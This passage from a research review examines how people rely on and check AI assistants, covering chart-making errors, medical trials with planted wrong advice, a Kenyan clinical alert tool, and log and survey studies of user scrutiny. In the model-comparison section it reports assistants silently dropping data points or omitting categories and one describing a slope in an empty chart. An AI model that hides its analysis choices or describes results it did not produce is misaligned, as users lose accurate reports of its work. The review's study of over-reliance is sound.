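| 2010 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

Over the 20 years, a line through the mean budgets falls by half, while a line through the total budgets doubles. The total is the number of films multiplied by the mean budget. The number of films grew fourfold and the mean halved, so the total doubled (4 × ½ = 2). Whenever the number of items grows by a larger factor than the mean shrinks, the total rises even though the mean falls.

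Both charts are arithmetically correct, but the mean is relevant to an investor who wants to know what a typical film costs, and the total to someone who wants to know how much was spent on all the films in the dataset. The total can mislead, because it rises if the people who compiled the dataset included more films from recent years.

The same thing could happen with machine 7. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it stopped 10 times last month for 12 minutes on average and 30 times this month for 6 minutes on average. Total lost time rose from 120 minutes to 180, while the average stoppage became half as long. If the production manager asks whether the stoppages are getting worse, they will look worse in a chart of totals and better in a chart of averages. She would see only one of these charts, and if its label does not state the calculation, she has no reason to suspect that the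 other exists.

### Checking a sentence against its own chart

A user who doubts a sentence from an assistant will naturally check it against the chart next to it, but the chart needs checking too. The assistant selects data, performs a calculation, draws the result and describes it in words. Comparing the words with the chart tests only the last step, so it can miss errors in the first three.

| Where the error arises | Do the words and the chart agree? | What could reveal the error |
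|---|---|---|
| Description: the text reports a rise where the line falls | No | Reading the chart |
| Drawing: the axis starts far above zero and exaggerates a difference | Often | Reading the axis |
| Calculation: the chart shows totals where the question needs averages | Yes | Seeing the method, or calculating separately |
| Source data: the log leaves out some stoppages | Yes | Information from outside the log |

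The same limit applies to a second chart if the assistant reuses the calculation behind the first.

A check is more useful the less likely it is to agree with a wrong answer than with a right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager thinks the calculation is 80% likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1). A second chart from the same calculation would match the first 95% of the time whether or not the calculation was right, so a match leaves her odds unchanged. A separate calculation from the original log might match 95% of the time if the first one was right and 10% of the time if it was wrong. A match then multiplies her odds by 9.5, to 38 to 1, or about 97%. A mismatch lowers her estimate to about 18%.

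Lee and colleagues recommend independent views of this kind, such as a chart next to summary figures that the software computes directly from the source data. They add that views that agree are consistent but may still be wrong, since both could rest on the same faulty log. They also recommend that assistants state important choices, such as mean or total, next to the chart, similar to displays that show users what context a chatbot is working from. They based these proposals on the failures they saw and did not test whether the proposals help.

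### Leaving the decisions to ChatGPT

Users differ in how many of these choices they make themselves. Lee and colleagues grouped the 60 sessions by what participants had written in their prompts. In 23 "delegator" sessions, the participant neither specified a chart design nor questioned ChatGPT's output. In the other 37, the "decision-maker" sessions, the participant did at least one of these. The labels apply to sessions, not people, and six participants switched types between tasks.

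Delegator sessions averaged 1.5 prompts, and 65% ended after the first. ChatGPT offered more unrequested interpretations in these sessions. It also made more inconsistent choices of analysis, at 0.32 per response compared with 0.14 in decision-maker sessions. Under these conditions, a user can receive a total when she needed a mean.

Decision-maker sessions averaged 3.8 prompts. They contained more faulty or ambiguous instructions, and all the unusable charts occurred in them. The rate of design flaws did not differ detectably between the two types of session, so taking more control did not reliably lead to better charts.

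Lee and colleagues state that their comparison shows only associations, so it does not establish that people should stop specifying what they want. Some of the bad charts may have caused the extra involvement. A participant who received a bad chart had a reason to question it or ask for a different design, and doing so would have placed her session in the decision-maker group.

The production manager's conversation has features of both types. She asks two follow-up questions, as an involved user would, but they are about the factory, not the assistant's method. She never specifies how to count lost minutes, so the assistant decides.

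### The same prompts on Gemini and Claude

The researchers sent the opening prompt from each session to two other assistants, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to see whether they had the same faults. This test involved no participants or follow-up questions.

| In response to 60 opening prompts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable charts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of design flaws | 2.47 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
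| Justifications of analysis or design | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Interpretations that the chart could not support | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Interpretations that were hard to see in the chart | 13 | 0 | 7 |

Gemini and Claude drew better charts, but both still made choices without disclosing them. Gemini left some film genres out of an analysis without justifying the omission. Claude often dropped data points, including apparent outliers, without mentioning it. In several cases, Claude described a chart that had failed to appear, once pointing out a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart.

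Users can tell that something is wrong when a chart is empty, but missing points in a polished interactive dashboard are much harder to notice. An assistant that draws better charts could therefore leave users with fewer visible signs of trouble. This comparison cannot show whether people check less as a result, because nobody was using the charts. It also does not show how well Gemini and Claude would handle a request for a repair, which is where many of the ChatGPT sessions went wrong.

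### Drawing uncertainty into the chart

Charts can also make a figure look more certain than its source. If an operator writes that machine 7 stood still for "nearly 40 minutes", a bar chart will show exactly 40. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) describes a system meant to preserve such qualifications. It gives a bar a wavy top when the source uses "nearly" or "approximately", adds hatching when the software inferred a value, and prints "N/A" where the text provides no number. Readers can click an inferred value to see the reasoning behind it.

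Twelve people tested the system. They matched charts to the correct source text with 85% accuracy and text to the correct chart with 76% accuracy. The markings worked consistently on bar and pie charts but poorly on line charts, which Zhang and colleagues say need a new design. Participants also read documents with and without the charts. They tended to report less mental effort with the charts, and nine of the twelve preferred them to plain text. Participants said the markings helped them verify claims about data.

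Zhang and colleagues also set out to measure comprehension, but the main findings they list concern matching, effort and preference, not a gain in comprehension. They compared their charts with plain text rather than with ordinary charts, so some participants may have liked having a chart at all, with or without wavy edges. The system is a tool for reading documents, and the researchers picked out the uncertain phrases by hand before an LLM processed them. An assistant in a factory would have to find such phrases itself, and the study provides no evidence on whether a wavy bar would make the production manager more cautious about stopping machine 7.

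## Randomised trials in medicine

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no expertise in the subject and little to lose from a wrong answer, whereas doctors have years of training and must answer for what happens to their patients. Most of the German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that the physician remained responsible for a clinical decision. Three trainees also recalled a case in which an LLM's output had risked strongly influencing them.

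Medical researchers routinely run randomised trials, in which they assign participants to groups at random. Some trials of AI randomise which doctors may use an assistant, and the difference between the groups measures the value of access. Others let every doctor use the assistant and randomise who receives wrong advice, so the difference measures the effect of the wrong advice. Most of these trials use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results, so that mistakes harm nobody.

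### Free use of ChatGPT

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half could use anything except an LLM. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

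The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no significant improvement but does not rule out a modest one. When the researchers gave the vignettes to ChatGPT alone, in three separate runs, its median score was 92%.

The physicians' final scores do not show whether poor questions or rejected answers held them back. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used ChatGPT. Physicians wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers gave ChatGPT the full vignette with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. A physician who asked about a single symptom may never have seen an answer as good as those that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts, or building tested prompts into the software.

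The benefit was much larger in a trial of physicians trained to use LLMs. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed the study. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. The LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

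Both groups had the training, so the comparison measures the effect of LLM access on trained physicians, not the effect of the training itself, although the paper's abstract presents the result as evidence that doctors need AI education. The physicians without an LLM also scored far lower than their American counterparts had, which left more room for improvement.

Later evidence is less extreme. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes another randomised trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks that revealed information in stages. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have AI training or when the LLM is part of a collaborative diagnostic workflow.

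### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that, unlike those above, controlled whether the advice was right. Researchers led by Lahore University of Management Sciences ran it between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes.

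The trial offered half the physicians unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians could also use conventional resources, and consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional. They read prepared recommendations, so the trial did not test conversation with ChatGPT.

| Average result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
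|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two results overlap heavily because a wrong top diagnosis lowers both. The scoring rule on Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, gives up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis but only 1 for each plausible alternative or correct finding. In an earlier version of the plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), the top diagnosis earned at most 2 points, as it did in Goh's trial. The 84.9% is therefore not comparable with the American physicians' scores.

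Optional consultation makes the trial more like ordinary practice, where doctors choose whether to consult AI. It also dilutes the measured effect, because some participants never see the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their average loss was 20 points (14 ÷ 0.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases would be about 40 points. The 40-point estimate assumes that the errors did not affect the other three cases, for instance by making physicians suspicious of correct advice.

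The design has a larger limitation, which is that nobody worked without AI. On the three altered vignettes, one group had wrong advice while the other had correct advice. The difference between them combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Two invented examples give the same gap for different reasons:

| Correct diagnoses | Without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Gap in the trial |
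|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors ignore wrong advice | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Wrong advice misleads doctors | 85% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

If the two groups in Pakistan did equally well on the unaltered cases, the unadjusted averages imply that physicians scored about 62% on the altered ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). If they would also have scored 62% on those cases without AI, the wrong advice did them no harm on average. The abstract attributes the difference between the groups to automation bias, which is plausible, but the trial needed a third group without ChatGPT to confirm it. Asking for a diagnosis before showing the advice would also have let the researchers calculate Schemmer's two measures of reliance.

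Each group had 22 physicians, so the intervals are wide and the size of the loss is uncertain. Because the errors were planted, the trial doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes on its own. If one recommendation in 20 were flawed, a loss of 28 points per flawed case (twice the average of 14) would lower the overall score by only 1.4 points. In practice, the loss per error might be higher, because doctors who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

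### A warning light for doubtful advice

Members of the same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They offered 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both groups received them. One group, assigned at random, also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that left physicians free to accept or reject the advice.

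The nudge combined two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of its general reliability. The second was a numerical rating for each case, with a red, orange or green light.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces the plan for the lights. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, an average rating of 80% would give a red light and an average of 95% would give an orange one.

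Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians again read prepared text. The plan excluded live conversation so that differences in prompting skill would not affect the comparison.

The published abstract does not report whether physicians with the nudge also rejected correct advice more often. The 7.6-point gain is an average over three flawed and three correct recommendations, so the changes in the average scores for flawed and correct cases must add up to 15.2 points. The nudge might have raised scores by 15.2 points on flawed cases without affecting the others, or raised them by 25.2 points on flawed cases and lowered them by 10 on correct ones.

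In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 was wrong, the nudge without side effects would raise the average score by about 0.8 points. The nudge that also discouraged physicians from accepting correct advice would lower the average by about 8 points, because the small losses would occur in 19 cases out of 20.

The trial also does not separate the effects of the two cues. The general accuracy figure is the same in every case, so it cannot help a physician tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. If the figure was above 50%, it overstated ChatGPT's reliability in this trial. The lights are more likely to explain the improvement, but they are also advice from AI. A physician who rejects a recommendation because its light is red may be relying on the output of three models instead of examining the case more carefully.

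It is also unclear how well the lights would work with natural errors. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and LLMs may detect these more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. Using models from different companies reduces this problem, but one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, came from the model family that supplied the recommendations. If all three raters shared a misconception about a disease, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

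### AI support for real patients

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, tested an LLM tool called AI Consult on real consultations. GPT-4o reads clinicians' electronic notes in the background and returns a green signal if it finds no problem, a yellow one with guidance for a minor concern, or a red one for a critical concern. Clinicians do not put questions to the tool as they would to a chatbot.

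WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert showed that his heart rate was raised, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert led her to information that was not in the notes, much as the production manager could learn more by inspecting machine 7 than by asking for another chart.

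In an earlier evaluation at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The evaluation covered nearly 40,000 visits, according to Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time, though the alerts may have been why clinicians took longer.

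At first, clinicians ignored more than 35% of the critical alerts. Sofi reports two deaths that following the alerts might have prevented, including one in which the clinician ignored several red alerts. Managers had to coach staff and track ignored alerts. This behaviour looks more like under-reliance than automation bias, but the share of ignored alerts alone does not prove under-reliance, because some of the alerts could have been wrong.

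*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. The trial randomly assigned officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

An independent panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged that officers with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the panel worked from the officers' notes, which AI Consult also checks for gaps, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping. More complete notes may still help the next clinician.

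The trial found no statistically significant difference in treatment failures, which were rare in both groups. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. That is about 14 times as many as took part. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe, but a trial too small to detect a benefit of a given size could also miss a harm of that size.

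The Kenyan results do not include how often clinicians followed wrong alerts, which is needed to calculate a rate of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial with real patients, tested PreA, a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The trial looked for signs of over-reliance in doctors' notes. If specialists had copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of specialists who worked without it. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

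The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It does make wholesale copying less likely. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments were usually close to what the specialists would have written themselves. And if doctors accepted a few wrong assessments, the average note might not change.

### Whether expertise and training protect doctors

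Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong advice but not eliminate it. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

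| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were fixed categories, not replies from an LLM. The wrong ones followed ten correct ones in a row, which gave the participants a reason to trust the product.

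This comparison, like the one in Pakistan, is between wrong and correct advice, and does not include people who received no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare wrong advice with none. Their diagnoses were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors and specialists do.

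A medical degree alone may not help much in recognising some kinds of AI error. DHInsights, a health-technology outlet, reports experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors appeared no better at recognising an AI's classification errors than laypeople in an earlier study by the same team. In one experiment, the doctors did not notice that a treatment was useless, even though patients recovered at the same rate without it. Because the laypeople took part in a separate study, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

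There is less evidence on AI training. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of instruction that included critical evaluation, so such a course does not by itself make wrong advice harmless. It might still reduce the harm, but testing this would require giving trained and untrained physicians the same wrong advice, and neither of the trials with planted errors included an untrained group.

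The timing of AI advice may matter as well as who reads it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, the researcher Xu describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgement. Physicians did too, and they deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

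The Kenyan tool avoids some of this risk because it comments on notes that a clinician has already begun to write. The voice-based copilot in the simulated consultations made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas. A doctor using a chatbot can describe her own diagnosis and ask for objections, but if she starts by asking what the patient might have, she sees the AI's opinion first, as the production manager did when she asked why output had fallen.

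## Conversation logs and surveys of users

In the experiments and trials, researchers chose the task and usually the errors. To find out how often people question an assistant in ordinary use, researchers need surveys or logs of real conversations. Logs contain everything users typed but nothing they did outside the chat. Surveys can cover what users did elsewhere, but the answers depend on their memory and on how they want to appear.

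### Accepting, checking and challenging

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 English-language conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the AI search service Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with the users' consent.

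A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read each pair along with some of the earlier conversation and gave the user's message one of four labels:

- **Accepting.** The user carries on without visibly questioning the answer. She does not have to say that she agrees.
- **Checking.** The user asks for evidence or confirmation but offers no answer of her own, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging.** The user says the answer is wrong or proposes a specific alternative, whether or not she is right.
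- **Not qualifying.** The answer made no checkable claim, or the message did not engage with it.

If a message both checked and challenged, the model labelled it as challenging. Biswas and Lin use "scrutiny" to cover both checking and challenging. Of the 368,644 qualifying messages, 28.7% showed scrutiny (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

These labels don't always match what people ordinarily call checking. When the production manager asks whether both shifts show the same pattern, her message would probably count as accepting because it builds on the first answer. Her question about the new batch of material might count as challenging because it suggests another cause.

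The model also mislabeled some messages. One person reviewed 200 messages from each of the three qualifying categories without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 92% of the challenging labels, 89% of the checking labels and 81% of the accepting labels. If every disputed acceptance was scrutiny, the true rate of scrutiny would be about 42% (28.7 + 0.19 × 71.3). Nobody has tested whether a second reviewer would classify the messages the same way.

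Biswas and Lin could study only answers that received a reply, so their data exclude the last answer in a conversation if the user wrote nothing after it. That may be the answer the user acts on. For example, the production manager stops machine 7 after the assistant's third answer, and these data would not record her decision.

### Appeals to authority and links to sources

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of qualifying answers contained wording that appeals to an outside authority, such as "research suggests", and 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address.

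In a check of about 20 answers that the software had flagged as appealing to authority, only 67% did. Applying that rate to all the flagged answers lowers the 31.9% to about 21% and the ratio to about 16 to 1, though the software may also have missed some appeals.

The 1.33% figure may understate how often users saw a source. The released ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no separate field for sources, so the record could omit a source panel that appeared on the user's screen. Perplexity's export does store sources in separate fields, and only 0.5% of its answers contained an explicit address. When Biswas and Lin also counted those fields, 39.8% of Perplexity's citation-like answers still had no preserved source. The gap between appeals to sources and actual links is large enough that it would remain despite considerable error, but its exact size is uncertain.

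Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer with a link than one without, after controlling for platform and topic. One possible reason is that the AI system included the link because the user had already asked for a source. People may also question factual answers more often, and factual answers are the most likely to contain links.

Wording that expressed uncertainty made little difference. Relative to accepting, checking was 10% more likely after such wording and challenging was 4% more likely. For example, if users normally checked 10 times for every 70 times they accepted, they would check 11 times after such wording. Of the eleven features Biswas and Lin studied, uncertainty was the only one they could link more closely to checking than to challenging across all the data, and the difference was just 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 10%).

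The pattern was stronger in conversations about technical problems, where users checked answers 8% more and challenged them 14% less when the wording was uncertain. A hedged answer may give the user less to dispute. But assistants probably hedge more on difficult questions, and users may have more doubts about those questions whatever the wording, so one cannot tell from the logs how users would respond if an assistant hedged more often.

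### Why scrutiny clusters

Some conversations contained far more scrutiny than others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. If every message had the same independent 28.7% chance of showing scrutiny, fewer than 3% of these conversations would have reached that level. Scrutiny-heavy conversations were more common when the user opened with a technical problem (14.0%) than with a writing task (5.2%).

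A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than a user who had just accepted an answer. This gap could arise even if questioning one answer had no effect on whether the user questioned the next. Suppose the chance of questioning an answer stays constant within each conversation, at 75% in one-fifth of conversations and 17% in the rest. Users would then question about 29% of answers overall. After questioning an answer, they would question the next one 47% of the time, because about half of these cases come from the conversations with the higher rate. After accepting an answer, they would question the next one 21% of the time, which gives a gap of 26 points.

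To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin compared messages within the same conversation. The gap then fell to about zero among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges and to 3.9 points among those with at least ten. A correction for a known bias in short sequences raised the five-exchange estimate to 7.6 points, but Biswas and Lin consider that correction unstable. Most of the 25.5-point gap therefore reflects differences between conversations. These could come from the user, the topic or the assistant. For example, even a trusting person will object repeatedly to an assistant that keeps making mistakes.

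The next table shows what users did after each type of message. It counts only cases in which they wrote again.

| User's previous message | Next: accepting | Next: checking | Next: challenging | Next: not qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenging | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

After checking an answer, users accepted the assistant's reply 43.8% of the time. Some may have received good evidence, while others may have accepted a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, as some participants did in Liu's experiment. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were true, so their data do not show which checks worked and which ended in an error.

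### Iteration and finished products on Claude

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It used a Claude model to record whether each whole conversation, rather than each reply, contained any of 11 behaviours, including checking facts, noticing missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The sample excluded greetings, small talk and conversations without several exchanges.

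In 85.7% of these conversations, the user iterated, building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations with iteration as in those without it, and pointed out missing context 4 times as often. Anthropic advises people to continue the conversation and challenge answers that seem wrong.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artefact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but evaluated less:

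| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artefact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Iteration and evaluation moved in opposite directions here, which is a reason not to treat iteration as a sign that users are checking the output. A user can ask for ten changes to a chart's colours and labels without asking where the numbers came from.

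Anthropic suggests that users may question a polished result less because it looks finished, which would fit the novices who rarely checked ChatGPT's charts. It also offers two harmless explanations, that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, and that users may test the product elsewhere. Running a program is a better check than asking Claude whether it works, but it leaves no evidence in the chat. Thirteen of the 24 behaviours in the framework Anthropic used take place outside the chat, so Anthropic could not measure them.

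Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model, and users who followed its advice to continue the conversation would use that product more. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the company states clearly that they are correlations. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis, because it used private conversations.

### How careful users could produce the correlation

Careful people may be more likely both to iterate and to question the AI's reasoning, so the 5.6-fold difference does not show that iterating makes people more critical. Suppose half of all conversations are with careful users, who question the reasoning in 40% of their conversations whether or not they iterate, and half are with hurried users, who never question it. If the careful users iterate more often, questioning will be more common in conversations with iteration, even though iterating has no effect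 on it.

| Type of user | Conversations with iteration | Of these, reasoning questioned | Conversations without iteration | Of these, reasoning questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 485 | 194 | 15 | 6 |
| Hurried | 372 | 0 | 128 | 0 |
| **Total** | **857** | **194 (22.6%)** | **143** | **6 (4.2%)** |

In the example, questioning is 5.4 times as common with iteration as without it, close to Anthropic's figure, even though iteration has no effect on anyone. The gap comes from selection, because the people who iterate were different to begin with. If a company told its hurried employees to iterate, a larger share of conversations would include iteration, but these employees would question no more than before.

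Real users don't divide this neatly, and selection may not explain the whole difference. A behaviour also has more chances to appear in a longer conversation. If each user message had a 5% chance of questioning the reasoning, about 10% of conversations with two user messages would contain such a question, compared with about 40% of those with ten. The definitions overlap too, because a user who questions the first answer hasn't simply accepted it and moved on. A poor answer could also cause both the questions and the further attempts.

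An experiment could separate these explanations by asking randomly chosen users to iterate and then measuring whether they find more errors. Anthropic says it wants to study whether encouraging iteration leads to more critical evaluation. How often users question answers would be a poor measure on its own, because a user who questions an answer can still end up with a wrong one.

### Trust and checking at work

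Surveys can reach people who never share their conversations. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with funding from the consulting and accounting firm KPMG.

One question was "How willing are you to trust AI?", and some respondents answered it about a particular use, such as healthcare. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The report describes 54% of people as "wary", a figure that combines the unwilling with the undecided. The correlation between willingness to trust AI and how much people used it was 0.48, so differences in trust accounted for about 23% of the variation in use.

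Trust and use can also move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. The two surveys had different participants, so they do not show how any one person's trust changed.

When asked how often they had ever relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% of employees answered "rarely" and 42% answered between "sometimes" and "very often". The report's summary combines these groups into two in three employees who rely on AI output without evaluating it, so the 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never". On another question, 56% said they verified the accuracy of AI output before using it "most of the time" or "always". The two results are compatible because someone who checks nearly everything but once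 skipped a check belongs in both groups. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% must be in both (66 + 56 − 100).

Gillespie and colleagues note that even in an anonymous survey, people may under-report careless use because they want to appear responsible. The same motive could inflate the share who say they verify AI output. Over half of employees (56%) said that using AI had led them to make mistakes in their work, but this figure can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

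### Confidence and critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three specific tasks they had done with it, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples. Specific tasks are easier to remember than general habits. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI assistants.

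For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and they answered yes for 59%. They had first seen illustrations of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code, which helped them understand the question but may also have encouraged them to answer yes. Critical thinking could also include setting a goal or rewriting a prompt, so the 59% does not measure how often people checked facts. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

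Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own ability to do it without AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Trust in the AI may have made people careless, or it may have matched the AI's reliability, as Lee and See recommend, since a user can sensibly spend less time checking what an assistant does reliably. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know whether the AI's answers were right.

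The link between self-confidence and critical thinking is also hard to interpret because the same person gave both ratings. Experts may really be better at examining an answer, but people who think highly of their own abilities may also be quicker to describe their work as critical thinking.

Participants generally said AI reduced the effort of thinking critically, though some of the effort moved from doing the task to verifying the result. Reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that the task was not important enough, and difficulty improving an answer in an unfamiliar field.

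### What people mean when they say they check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 members of the American public in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a collaboration between Google, which sells such tools, and the Ad Council Research Institute. They asked, in an open question, whether people checked the results of generative AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never.

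Only 13% of respondents wrote that they "always" checked the AI's results, and 25% mentioned comparing them with other sources. Those who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. Some had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this misses errors that are hard to spot. The plausible wrong answers in Yazan's quiz were hard to spot.

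The 75% is compatible with the much lower scrutiny rate in the logs because Kelley and colleagues counted people who check at least sometimes, while Biswas and Lin counted individual messages. If each message had an independent 28.7% chance of showing scrutiny, about 82% of users would question at least one of five answers. People in the survey could also have checked answers through a search engine, which the logs would not record.

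Self-reports are good evidence of what people believe about AI and why they say they do or don't check its answers. They are weaker evidence of how often people check, and they cannot show whether the checks find errors. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), university students reported a high level of verification but less improvement in their ability to judge an output's accuracy. One student recounted figures by hand and another ran code, but a third stressed that users need to know the subject to evaluate what they find. The production manager could truthfully report in a survey that she had checked the assistant's answer, even though her follow-up questions did not test its method.

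Researchers can test a questionnaire against behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a 13-question scale of critical thinking that covers verification, motivation and reflection. The scale's developers compared people's scores with their judgements of specific claims. This comparison can show whether people who say they think critically about AI are also better at judging its answers.

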